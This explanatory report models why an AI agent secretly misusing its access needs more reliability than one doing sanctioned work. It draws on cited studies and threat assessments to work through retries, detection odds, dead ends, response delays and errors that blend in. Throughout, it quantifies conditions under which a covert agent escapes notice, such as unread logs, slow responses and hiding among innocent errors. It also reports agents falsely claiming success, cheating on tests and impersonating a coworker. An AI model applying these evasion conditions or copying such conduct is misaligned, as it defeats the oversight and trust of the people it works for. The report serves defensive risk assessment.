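# Why an AI agent misusing its access in secret needs to be more reliable than one working openly

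## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a company's cloud account, that works towards a goal through a long series of actions. Most of what agents do is sanctioned work, meaning tasks that somebody has told them to do and in which people can see the agent's errors, correct it and let it retry. In covert misuse, an agent uses access it holds or has gained to take a series of actions against the wishes of the people responsible for the system. The misuse succeeds only if those people do not notice in time. Researchers who assess the risks from AI agents have argued that covert misuse requires a more reliable agent than sanctioned work does. If they are right, there is some protection for as long as agents remain error-prone.

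Suppose a company asks an agent to move a customer database to a new server. A script crashes. The agent then runs one failing command over and over, and later sends a burst of retries to a server that keeps refusing them. Finally, it reports that every record has arrived, when a tenth of them haven't. An engineer reads the log, changes a setting and restarts the job, and the move finishes two days late. Now suppose the same agent, with the same access, makes the same four errors while copying credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems) that nobody asked it to touch.

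| Error | Cost while moving the database | Cost while copying credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | A delay, until the agent or an engineer restarts the job | An error report from a place where the agent had no business, which may lead someone to ask why |
| Loop | Wasted computing time, until someone stops the run | The same improper request in the log many times over, each one a further chance for someone to notice |
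| Burst of retries | Perhaps a locked account, which an engineer unlocks | Perhaps a locked account and an alert, with nobody the agent can ask for help |
| False success | Missing records, which a check of the new database should reveal | Later steps that depend on credentials the agent doesn't really have, and that fail in their turn |

All four are visible errors, meaning failures that leave a sign someone could notice. With a false success (the agent believes or reports that a step worked when it did not), the sign may appear late, when somebody checks the work or a later step breaks.

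These are ordinary mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and classified 6,967 mistakes. Rejected commands and repeated actions were the most common faults in how agents acted, and some agents wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing check. Errors in sanctioned work can also be serious. In one run that counted as solved, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment. The two columns of the table differ in what happens when somebody notices an error. Being noticed usually helps an agent finish sanctioned work, but it may end an attempt at covert misuse.

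### Three premises and a conclusion

The argument runs as follows:

1. Covert misuse tolerates fewer visible errors than sanctioned work, since any one of them may lead to exposure, the event in which someone notices the misuse and acts to stop it.
2. Nobody is there to correct course when the agent goes wrong.
3. Long tasks contain many steps, a step being one part of a task that must succeed before the next can begin.

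An agent reliable enough for long authorised tasks may still be too unreliable for covert ones of the same length. The closest published statement of this is in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), which describes a risk assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. According to this account, a rogue agent has to get "a long chain of things right without a single catastrophic mistake" to spread and avoid shutdown for weeks. The claim compares only tasks of the same length, so an agent might still be able to complete a covert act of three or four steps. The claim also doesn't cover whether any agent would try.

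The idea that one slip can be enough to fail is older than AI agents. Security specialists had long talked of a "defender's dilemma", in which an intruder needs to break into only one machine to compromise a whole organisation. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, described the reverse: once the intruder is inside, the defender needs to detect only one indicator of the intruder's presence to start a response, and discovery becomes more likely as the intrusion spreads. He added that detection depends on how much the defenders can see, which security teams often don't control. This condition also applies to AI agents, since a crash in a log that nobody reads sets back a covert agent no more than it sets back an agent doing its job.

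An agent acting in secret can also be caught without making a mistake, because even successful actions leave a footprint, the traces in logs, bills and network records. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, declared a security incident in its own agent testing after general monitoring detected unusual network traffic, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The footprint is a separate obstacle from unreliability, and an agent that stopped making errors would still face it.

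An agent may be much less reliable when nobody corrects it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how the company's researchers use coding agents, looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Of the tasks of this length that succeeded over the previous six months, more than half had involved at least one human intervention. Some interventions may only have saved time, so the figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without help. Still, the success rate for sanctioned work of this length depends partly on the people supervising it.

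An agent acting in secret still gets some correction. A failed command returns an error message whether or not anyone authorised it, and Rahman and colleagues found that much of agents' recovery from mistakes depends on such feedback. Software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases and still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error reports revealed what they had missed. Agents doing general computer work usually noticed their first mistake, but had poorer feedback to help them fix it and solved only 19% of tasks. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own first mistake in about one run in seven.

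A covert agent could still see whether a command ran, but it would often get no feedback on whether a person had become suspicious, and experimenting to find out would be dangerous. 80,000 Hours, drawing on METR's tests, reports that agents are much weaker where trial and error is difficult or risky. An earlier METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), noted that agents struggled in environments without clear feedback loops. Secrecy may therefore make errors more frequent as well as more serious.

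### Error compounding and the time horizon

The premise about long tasks rests on a piece of arithmetic. Write *p* for the per-step success rate, the chance that one attempt at a step succeeds, and *n* for the number of steps. If the steps are independent and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(finish) = pⁿ, so that 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077, or about 8%.

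An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish a fifty-step task in about 8% of attempts. Doubling the task to a hundred steps squares that chance, to roughly 0.6%. Error compounding is this fall in the chance of finishing as the number of steps that must all succeed grows. Small gains in reliability per step can therefore greatly increase the chance of finishing. An agent that gets each step right 98.6% of the time finishes fifty steps about half the time, and one at 99.8% finishes about 90% of the time.

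This simple formula assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. That is plainly false for sanctioned work, and much of the reason agents are useful is that they can recover from errors. The assumption is closer to true for covert misuse but still too strict. A better model would let the agent retry, with each failed attempt carrying some chance of exposure.

The 0.95 is only an illustration, but measured success rates are close to it. Rahman and colleagues found that after a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. If those rates held steady, an agent would complete fifty steps without a mistake about 22% of the time in software engineering and 7% in computer use. But mistakes come in clusters, contrary to the assumption that steps are independent. Right after a wrong step, the next was wrong 40.4% of the time in software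 engineering and 58.1% in computer use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a looser example of the same tendency, a chatbot whose persona drifted over long conversations until Microsoft limited their length.

Clustering matters for secrecy because a run that has gone wrong once tends to go wrong several times in a row, which may give an observer several things to notice. But many mistakes are inconspicuous. In 84.1% of the failed software-engineering and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own. A "mistake" in these data is any wrong decision, whether or not an observer would have spotted it, so the percentages don't measure the rate of visible errors. If a covert attempt fails unnoticed, the agent may be free to try again.

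Steps are hard to count in practice, and researchers usually measure what agents can do by their time horizon instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can act on its own.

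The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Even higher rates may matter when one visible error can end the whole attempt, but METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) showed that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did. This pattern would be expected if long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed. Under that assumption, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so a model that completes sixteen-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about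 fourteen minutes.

Ord has since concluded that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on, rather than staying constant. Zhao (2026) quotes this conclusion in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, but argues that time-horizon curves can't settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. For a given 50% horizon, a declining rate would make the 99% horizon even shorter than a constant rate would, because more of the failures would come early. In either case, success falls as tasks get longer. Benchmark horizons may also overstate how well agents do on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam estimates from company data that on real work agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

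### An agent alone and an agent with an attacker behind it

So far the agent has been acting on its own. Much of the argument no longer applies when a human attacker directs the agent against somebody else's systems. The attacker wants secrecy as much as a lone agent would, and a visible error can still reveal the operation to the victim. But the attacker can correct for the agent's errors by reading its reports, throwing out the false ones, and deciding whether to go on.

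Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case of this kind. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude model for most of the work and stepped in themselves at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign. Claude occasionally reported false successes, making up credentials or claiming to have extracted secret information that was in fact public. A person who tries made-up credentials soon finds out that they don't work. Anthropic calls the problem a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This fits the claim, because a handful of human decisions can make up for a good deal of unreliability, and the errors would have been harder to recover from without people involved.

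The claim therefore applies fully only to an agent acting on its own. The most developed form of such behavior is what METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

### Why it matters whether agents could get away with it

Suppose a company runs thousands of agents for a year and finds no covert misuse. That record can't rule out misuse that nobody found. Even if there was none, the record alone can't show whether the agents were unwilling to misuse their access, unable to get away with it, or both. This matters because the next model could be able to hide misuse even if its dispositions are the same.

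Clumsy misbehaviour is informative for the same reason. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on software tasks more than any public model METR had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR found the obviousness of the cheating partly reassuring, since it suggested that more serious problems would come to light too. A sharp drop in such behaviour in later models could make METR more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. Since either a rise or a fall in bad behaviour could be cause for concern, evaluators need to test separately how well agents can hide misuse.

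80,000 Hours argues that until 2026, one could say with confidence that agents were too unreliable for their motives to matter much, but that this reassurance now depends at least partly on companies taking active countermeasures. Developers are also working to remove the protection that unreliability provides. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), even leading agents are still unreliable enough to hamper their deployment in many contexts. This gives every developer a commercial reason to make agents more reliable, and an agent that fails less often at its job will probably fail less often at covert misuse as well.

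## How errors compound when a failed step can expose the attempt

To allow for retries, the formula pⁿ needs one more number, the chance that a failed attempt leads to exposure. The resulting model is an illustration made for this report, although researchers have published several models with a similar structure. Its probabilities are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and they don't describe any real agent.

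### From one step to fifty

Suppose the agent copying credentials without permission gets each step right 95% of the time, and its failed attempts have a visibility, *v*, of 10%, meaning that one failure in ten exposes the agent. After any other failure, it tries the step again with the same chances. If a thousand such agents attempt the same step, 950 succeed on the first try and 50 fail. People notice five of the failures and stop those agents. The other 45 try again, and about 43 succeed. Within a few rounds, about 995 agents have passed the step and people have stopped the other five.

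In general, an attempt succeeds with chance *p*, leads to exposure with chance (1 − p)v, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The chance of passing the step before exposure, *s*, is the chance of succeeding at once, plus the chance of succeeding after one unnoticed failure, after two, and so on:

s = p + (1 − p)(1 − v)p + [(1 − p)(1 − v)]²p + … = p / (p + (1 − p)v).

If the agent can retry after each unnoticed failure, *s*, the chance that it completes the step before being exposed, depends only on the ratio of successes to exposures. At p = 0.95, successes outnumber failures by 19 to 1. If one failure in ten leads to exposure, successes outnumber exposures by 190 to 1, so *s* is 190/191, or about 99.5%.

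An agent must pass every step of a covert task to complete it, so its chance of completing *n* steps is sⁿ. The table shows the results for fifty steps. Its last column uses the rearranged formula, p = sv / (1 − s + sv), to give the per-step success rate an agent would need for a 90% chance of finishing.

| Chance that a failure leads to exposure (*v*) | Chance of finishing at p = 95% | *p* needed for a 90% chance of finishing |
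|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Anything above zero |
| 0.01 | 97% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 97.9% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 8% | 99.8% |

An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and retries when it fails, will fail about 2.6 times on average while completing fifty steps. If nobody could ever notice these failures, they would only slow it down a little. But if each failure has a 10% chance of leading to exposure, there is a 23% chance that one of them ends the attempt, and that chance grows as the task gets longer.

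Whether secrecy requires much more reliability therefore depends on how closely the agent is watched. If every failure exposes the agent, it can fail on only about one attempt in 475 and still usually finish. If only one failure in a hundred exposes it, the agent will usually finish even when it fails on one attempt in six, which is poor reliability by ordinary standards.

The same reasoning gives the length of task an agent could complete in secret. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates task length for an agent that never corrects errors. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the agent can complete ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps half the time, which is about 13 steps at *p* = 0.95. Replacing *p* with *s* allows for retries and, with *p* still at 0.95, raises the number to about 132 at *v* = 0.1 and about 1,300 at *v* = 0.01. Cutting either visibility or the error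 rate tenfold lengthens the task about tenfold.

When a new model fails half as often as the last one, the people monitoring it need to notice roughly twice the share of its failures to keep the same protection. Once they are noticing every failure, any further drop in the failure rate reduces that protection.

Like pⁿ, the model ignores that mistakes tend to cluster. This clustering may explain why *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that success fell faster on long tasks than independent errors would predict. The model also treats every step as equally important, which is rarely true. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes a model of text generation in which errors matter at a few key decision points, while the error rate elsewhere approaches zero given enough context. A covert task may similarly have only a few steps at which a failure would attract attention.

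### Published models of the same kind

When a process can end in any of several ways, statisticians speak of competing risks, or competing hazards. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, applied this idea to agents that exceed their authority. In Bouke's model, each attempt may end the run in authorised completion, a safe stop or an "escape", which is an effect the operator didn't allow. Otherwise the agent makes another attempt. If the chances stay constant, the long-run probability of an escape is *e*/*h*, where *e* is the chance per attempt of an escape and *h* is the chance per attempt of any ending. The formula for *s* is the same ratio with success in place of escape. The chain of *n* steps is an addition to Bouke's model, in which a single escape ends the run. An escape in that model also doesn't have to be secret, although concealment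 can lower the chance that a monitor stops the agent.

In Bouke's model, a monitor that only observes doesn't change how a run ends, so *v* here should count only failures that lead somebody to act. The model also limits the number of attempts. That limit applies here too, but the table above allows unlimited retries, which overstates how often unreliable agents succeed. With p = 0.83 and v = 0.01, an agent finishes fifty steps about 90% of the time with unlimited retries, but only 71% of the time with three attempts at each step. The same limit hardly affects an agent that succeeds on 95% of attempts.

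The retry model is also a simple absorbing Markov chain, a process that moves randomly between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, until it reaches one it can't leave. Here the final states are completion and exposure. Kemeny and Snell developed the mathematics of such chains, and Cheung used them to study software reliability. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits chains of this type to records of agents' runs to estimate how likely an agent is to succeed before failing fatally. In seven controlled set-ups, its predictions of how success depends on the number of steps were within about five percentage points of the results in data held back for testing. The method has not yet been tested on raw records from widely used agent benchmarks. It includes a check on whether the next state depends only on the current one, which the retry model also assumes.

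The closest precedent for including detection in a chain of steps comes from research on human attackers. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, models an intrusion into the control network of a power grid. Each hour, the attacker may advance a step, stay put, or trigger a detection that sends the attack back to the start. The paper estimates the chance of getting through undetected at "perhaps in the neighborhood of 4%". The retry formula gives 3.9%. It divides the chance of success at each step by the combined chance of success and detection, then multiplies the results together.

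Most of that difficulty comes from two steps, which the attacker passes undetected only 25% and 39% of the time. Without them, the chance of getting through would be about 40%. An agent that does well on most steps of a covert task may therefore still be very unlikely to finish it, and its average success rate can hide this. The probabilities are rough because Outkin and colleagues took them from published research and expert judgement. They also found that an attacker who can keep starting again is very likely to succeed eventually, so the low overall chance of success applies to a single attempt.

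Some models treat detection as a single event. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) multiplies the chances of five events, the last of which is that monitoring fails. This is simpler to estimate, but it leaves out how the agent's chance of escaping detection falls with each extra attempt.

None of this work supplies a value for *v*. Estimating it would require a record of the unauthorised attempts that failed and what people did about each one. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of agents, and 79 recorded no distinction between out-of-scope attempts that the system blocked and those that took effect. Reports of real incidents describe the attempt that worked, but not how many failed before it. The table therefore shows how much reliability an agent would need at a given level of visibility, but the level in any real company is unknown.

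### Dead ends and the loss of human help

The retry model, in which the agent can always try again, leaves out failures that the agent can't recover from by itself. It may lock an account it needs, delete a file that later steps depend on, or keep returning to a mistaken plan. In sanctioned work, a person could unlock the account, restore the file or point out the mistake. A covert agent can't ask for this help without revealing what it is doing.

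Let *f* be the chance that an attempt ends in a dead end and *e* the chance that it ends in exposure. The remaining failures are harmless, and the agent retries after them. Then

s = p / (p + f + e).

Suppose again that the agent succeeds on 95% of attempts. Suppose also that 1% of attempts are dead ends, 0.5% lead to exposure if the work is covert, and the other 3.5% fail harmlessly.

| Circumstances | Chance of passing one step | Chance of finishing fifty steps |
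|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned work, and a person resolves every dead end | 100% | 100% |
| Sanctioned work, and a person resolves nine dead ends in ten | 99.9% | 95% |
| Sanctioned work, and nobody helps | 99.0% | 59% |
| Covert misuse | 98.4% | 46% |

With these numbers, losing human help does more damage than the risk of exposure. An agent working openly but alone finishes 59% of the time, and the need for secrecy lowers that by 13 percentage points. Other values of *f* and *e* would change the proportions, but the two always enter the formula in the same way. For the current attempt, getting stuck is as bad as getting caught. Getting stuck may matter less afterwards, because an agent that is stuck but unnoticed could start on something else.

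Real agents probably reach dead ends more often than one failure in five. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,403 errors from agents that were operating computers and websites without outside help. The agents recovered from 725 of them, just over half, with a rate of 54.8% in general computer tasks but only 32.8% in web tasks. Recovery usually took two or three steps, although the slowest took 78. If half the failures of an agent with a 95% success rate were dead ends, it would finish fifty steps only 27% of the time, even if nobody objected to what it was doing.

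The data also offer some support for multiplying the steps' chances of success together. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none, and 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some. Fixing most of the errors apparently helped little if one remained. But agents still completed a fifth of the tasks in which they fixed no errors, so an unrecovered error does not always end the attempt, and the unrecovered half overstates *f*. The easier tasks may also have had errors that were easier to fix. Agents are also getting better at recovery. On tasks where all three of the models tested made errors, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%, though both models are now old.

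Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's skill. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 of 58 runs, a content filter at the company supplying the model cut off the directing agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software still printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In sanctioned work, someone who saw the filter's error message could restart the run.

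Wang and colleagues also offer a model of why recovery matters. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of all runs survive a hundred steps. If contaminated runs have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% of all runs survive. These figures are also illustrative, but the model is more realistic in one respect, because an error can ruin a run only after a delay. In sanctioned work, people can use that delay to step in.

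People often intervene in an agent's work. According to a survey of 86 deployed systems that Wang and colleagues cite, 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. An agent that goes wrong in such a system loses at most ten steps of work before somebody can correct it. The same agent working in secret for fifty steps would have to do without about four of these interventions. In the table, people would need to rescue the agent in only 41% of fifty-step tasks, but at OpenAI, people intervened in more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded. A dead-end rate of 1% may therefore be too low.

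Some evidence suggests that human correction matters less than this. Wang and colleagues had an AI model review 95 failed runs and judge which safeguards could have caught each error. It judged that human review could have caught only a third of the failures, while an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught 74%. Nobody has tested these judgements by rerunning the agents with the safeguards in place, and the runs were mostly short question-answering tasks with no people involved. Still, a person who checks a run occasionally won't resolve every dead end, so the first row of the table is an ideal case.

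### When the agent doesn't know that it has failed

An agent retries a step only if it knows the step failed. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent used its administrator rights on the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner", then sent its question to a different coworker. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The agent could have written to the right person at any time, but it believed it already had.

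This was a false success, which counts as a dead end in the retry model. If an agent with a 95% success rate mistakes one failure in five for a success, *f* is 1%, and its chance of finishing fifty steps falls to 59%, even without any risk of exposure. Anyone who looked at the chat could also see the renamed account. A covert agent that made the same mistake would be stuck and would have left an obvious sign of its presence.

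More retries don't fix errors that the check misses. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses a system that produces a result, checks it, and tries again until the check accepts one or the attempts run out. The chance of getting a step right is at least (1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α), where *R* is the number of attempts allowed, *ρ* the chance that the check rejects a result, and *α* the chance that an accepted result is wrong. More attempts bring the first factor closer to 1 but don't change the second. If 1% of accepted results are wrong, the agent gets every step of a fifty-step task right at most about 61% of the time, however often it retries. To improve on that, the agent has to produce better results or check them better.

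Agents are poor at this kind of checking. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time estimated their chances at 77%, and reviewing the finished work tended to make them worse at telling successes from failures. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, tools deliberately returned faulty results. Agents flagged the fault in 91% of trials when it came with an explicit error, but in only 59% when it was a plausible wrong value. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, found a similar difference. When agents had documentation, they recovered from about 55% of errors in executing a command, but never from leaving part of a task undone.

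Agents often fail despite having evidence that they are wrong. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents had seen or received something that contradicted their mistaken belief before the run ended. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Even when something flagged a problem, the response never fully removed the error. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same loop returned in another form. Because these runs all failed, they can't show how often agents catch such errors and succeed. But they suggest that, for a covert agent, error messages are a weak substitute for a person who can tell it that it has misunderstood.

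An agent can also make the opposite mistake and retry a step that has already worked. In the retry model, a failed attempt changes nothing, but in practice a reply can get lost after the action has gone through. In UndoBench, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simply retrying after a lost acknowledgement duplicated the action's external effects in 53% of trials. Someone who receives the same message twice, or finds two copies of a file, has one more reason to investigate.

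### Exposure without any error

So far, only failures have carried a risk of exposure, but successful actions leave traces too. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of exposing the agent, whether or not it works. Even an agent that never makes a mistake then has only about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of getting through fifty actions undetected.

Errors make the footprint larger, because each retry is another action. With a footprint risk *u* per action, the chance of passing a step becomes

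s = (1 − u)p / [1 − (1 − u)(1 − p)(1 − v)].

At p = 0.95 and u = 0.01, the agent finishes fifty steps about 59% of the time even if its failures are no more likely to expose it than its successes. If each failure adds a 10% risk of exposure, the chance of finishing drops to 45%. To have a 90% chance of finishing, an agent that never failed a step would need to keep the risk of exposure per action to about 0.2%.

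These figures are based on the assumption that each action carries a separate risk. In practice, one person reading one log may discover fifty actions at once, or nobody may read it until long after the agent has finished. Evidence can also build up gradually. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (2019) models a defender who samples some of the attacker's moves, including successful ones, and whose chance of blocking the next move depends on how many samples they already have. The attacker in this model can survive being noticed once, but what the defender has learned affects the rest of the attack.

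The risk of detection may continue after the last step. In the model of the power grid, an attacker who has reached the final position still faces a 5% chance of detection every hour. If that rate held, the attacker would have a 29% chance of staying there unnoticed for a day.

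## Conditions that lower or raise the reliability needed

The retry model assumes that every step has the same chance of failure and that exposure stops the agent at once. Real agents and companies differ from this in ways that often lower the reliability the agent needs. The model also leaves out how long the secret has to last, which can greatly raise the reliability needed.

### Errors that come together

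Suppose an agent understands its task from the start in half of its runs and gets 99.9% of steps right in those. In the other half it misunderstands something and gets only 90.1% right, so its average is 95%. If any error ends the attempt, an agent with the same average but independent errors would finish fifty steps in 8% of runs. This agent finishes in 48%, because it nearly always succeeds when it understands the task, and almost all of its other runs would have failed even at 95% accuracy.

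In general, for a given average success rate, differences between runs can only raise the share of runs that finish, a consequence of Jensen's inequality. The error rates that Rahman and colleagues measured in software engineering imply that about 4.8% of an agent's steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were spread evenly, about 9% of fifty-step runs would be free of mistakes; clustering raises that share to about 22%. For computer use, the same calculation gives 0.3% with evenly spread errors and 7% with clustered ones.

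The simple formula therefore underestimates the agent's chances, and correlated errors lower the reliability it needs. In the example with two kinds of run, an agent that wants a 90% chance of finishing needs an average success rate of 99.4% per step, where independent errors would require 99.8%. That allows it about three times as many errors. But to reach that average, it has to make about 95% of its runs sound. An agent that misunderstands one task in five will fail about a fifth of the time, however careful it is with the rest. It also may not know which kind of run it is in, since the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested judged their own chances badly.

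Companies also differ in how often they notice failures. If every company notices one failure in ten, the agent with a 95% success rate per step that can retry after unnoticed failures finishes fifty steps 77% of the time. If nine companies in ten never read their logs and the tenth catches every failure, the average chance of noticing a failure is the same, but the agent finishes 91% of the time. Out of a thousand such attempts spread evenly across companies, about 92 would be discovered, all at the companies that read their logs.

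### Many attempts

An agent that usually fails might still succeed if it, or copies of it, can try often enough. Suppose an attempt takes fifty steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake exposes the attempt. Each attempt then has a 7.7% chance of success. If exposing one attempt has no effect on the others, ten attempts give a 55% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.923¹⁰).

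If the first exposure ends all further attempts, ten attempts in sequence are no more likely to succeed than one, because the agent can make the other nine only if the first has already succeeded. Most real cases probably fall between this and attempts that don't affect each other, since people who catch one agent may or may not look for others.

| Chance that one exposure ends the remaining attempts | Chance that at least one of ten attempts in sequence succeeds |
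|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 100% | 8% |

When one agent's failure exposes all the others, running their attempts at the same time makes success much less likely. If ten copies work through a 50-step task at the same pace, all ten must complete 49 steps before any of them can complete the fiftieth. That requires 490 successes in a row, which has a chance of about one in 80 billion if each step succeeds 95% of the time.

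The 55% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent, which probably makes it too high. Copies of the same model are likely to share misconceptions. If all ten misread the same error message, the nine extra attempts don't raise the chance of success.

### The defender's dilemma and the intruder's dilemma

Security specialists have long disagreed about whether it matters more that an intruder needs to succeed only once (the defender's dilemma) or that a defender needs to spot the intruder only once (the intruder's dilemma). The origin of the phrase "defender's dilemma" is unclear, but Bejtlich treated it as familiar in 2009, and it later became the title of a RAND report by Libicki, Ablon and Webb. The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks attack is easier than defence on the internet, mainly because modern networks are very complex and because the attacker can choose the time and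 method, while the defender has to secure against every type of attack.

Bejtlich proposed the intruder's dilemma during an argument with people on Daily Dave, a security mailing list, who he thought had overlooked it. He argued that an intruder can't escape the problem by compromising only a few machines, because even one compromised machine shows various signs of intrusion. The hard part for the defender is knowing where and when to look, and what to look for.

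The two dilemmas can both hold because they apply to different stages of an intrusion. If an intruder has a 3% chance of breaking into each of a company's hundred machines, the chance of getting into at least one is 95%. If the intruder then leaves a hundred traces inside, and the defender has a 3% chance of noticing each, the chance that the defender notices at least one is also 95%.

An agent that misuses access it already has doesn't need to break in, so it starts at the second stage, where the odds favor the defender. If it later needs access to something else, it gains some of the advantage an intruder has when breaking in, because there may be many weaknesses to try, but each failed attempt leaves another trace for the defender to find.

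### Finishing before anyone responds

Suppose people take three days on average to respond to an error, and the delays follow an exponential distribution, meaning that a response is equally likely in any given hour however long the error has already waited. If an agent makes a visible error at the very start of a six-hour task, the chance that the response comes in time is

1 − exp(−0.25/3) ≈ 0.08, or about 8%.

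If the agent makes an error halfway through, the chance that a response stops it before it finishes is about 4%. Slow responses greatly lower the reliability needed. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and retries after each failure, finishes fifty steps only 8% of the time if every failure stops it immediately. If every failure instead triggers a response that takes three days on average, the agent finishes at least 81% of the time. Speed is probably the most serious objection to the claim that covert misuse requires high reliability, since agents work fast and the people who could stop them may be asleep.

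The advantage shrinks quickly for longer tasks. With the same three-day average, a response to an early error has a 28% chance of arriving in time if the task takes a day, and a 90% chance if it takes a week.

An average response time can also hide some very fast responses. Suppose an automatic control stops the agent at once in one case in ten, and people take somewhat longer over the rest, which keeps the average at three days. The chance of stopping a six-hour task is then about one in six, twice as high as before. A company that wants to catch fast agents would do better to automate a small share of its responses than to cut a few hours from its typical response time. Companies' actual response times vary widely.

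An agent that finishes before it is discovered may still gain nothing if the company can undo what it did. If an agent copies a set of passwords in six hours and the company discovers this two days later, the company can change the passwords, so the agent gains only if it has already used them. But if it has published private data or destroyed the only copy of something, the company discovers this too late to undo it. Human conspiracies can also succeed even if they are later discovered. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many plots need only temporary and imperfect secrecy.

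### Errors that look innocent

Agents make so many honest mistakes that people may dismiss a suspicious one. Suppose the agents at a company make 500 odd-looking but innocent errors a day, and the staff have time to investigate 20. If a covert agent's errors look just like the rest, each has about a 4% chance of being investigated. Even if every investigation uncovers the truth, an agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would get through fifty steps without being caught about 90% of the time.

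As agents become more reliable, a covert agent gives itself away less often, but it also has fewer innocent errors to hide among, and the two effects can cancel out. Suppose the next model makes a tenth as many errors, in both sanctioned work and covert misuse. The staff now face 50 innocent errors a day and can investigate 40% of them. The covert agent fails a tenth as often, but each failure is ten times as likely to be investigated, so its chance of finishing fifty steps is still 90%. The effects continue to cancel out until the staff can investigate every odd-looking error.

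The example depends on the company keeping the same number of agents and investigators. If it responds to the improvement by running ten times as many agents, the staff again face 500 errors a day, and the covert agent is better off than before.

Some errors are more suspicious than others. A crash in a script that an agent was told to run looks like a bug, but a refused request for the payroll database is harder to explain if the agent was hired to fix a website. Weak evidence can also add up if somebody connects the errors. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a one in 10,000 chance that an agent is misusing its access, and then sees ten separate errors, each twice as likely from a covert agent as from an innocent one. The odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which brings the probability to about 9%, a risk few companies would ignore.

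### Secrets that have to last

The conditions described so far favour quick acts. An agent that has to stay hidden for months risks exposure every day, even if it has nothing left to do. If the daily risk is 1%, its chance of remaining hidden is 40% after 90 days and 16% after 180. To have a 90% chance of staying hidden for 180 days, it would have to keep the daily risk below about one in 1,700.

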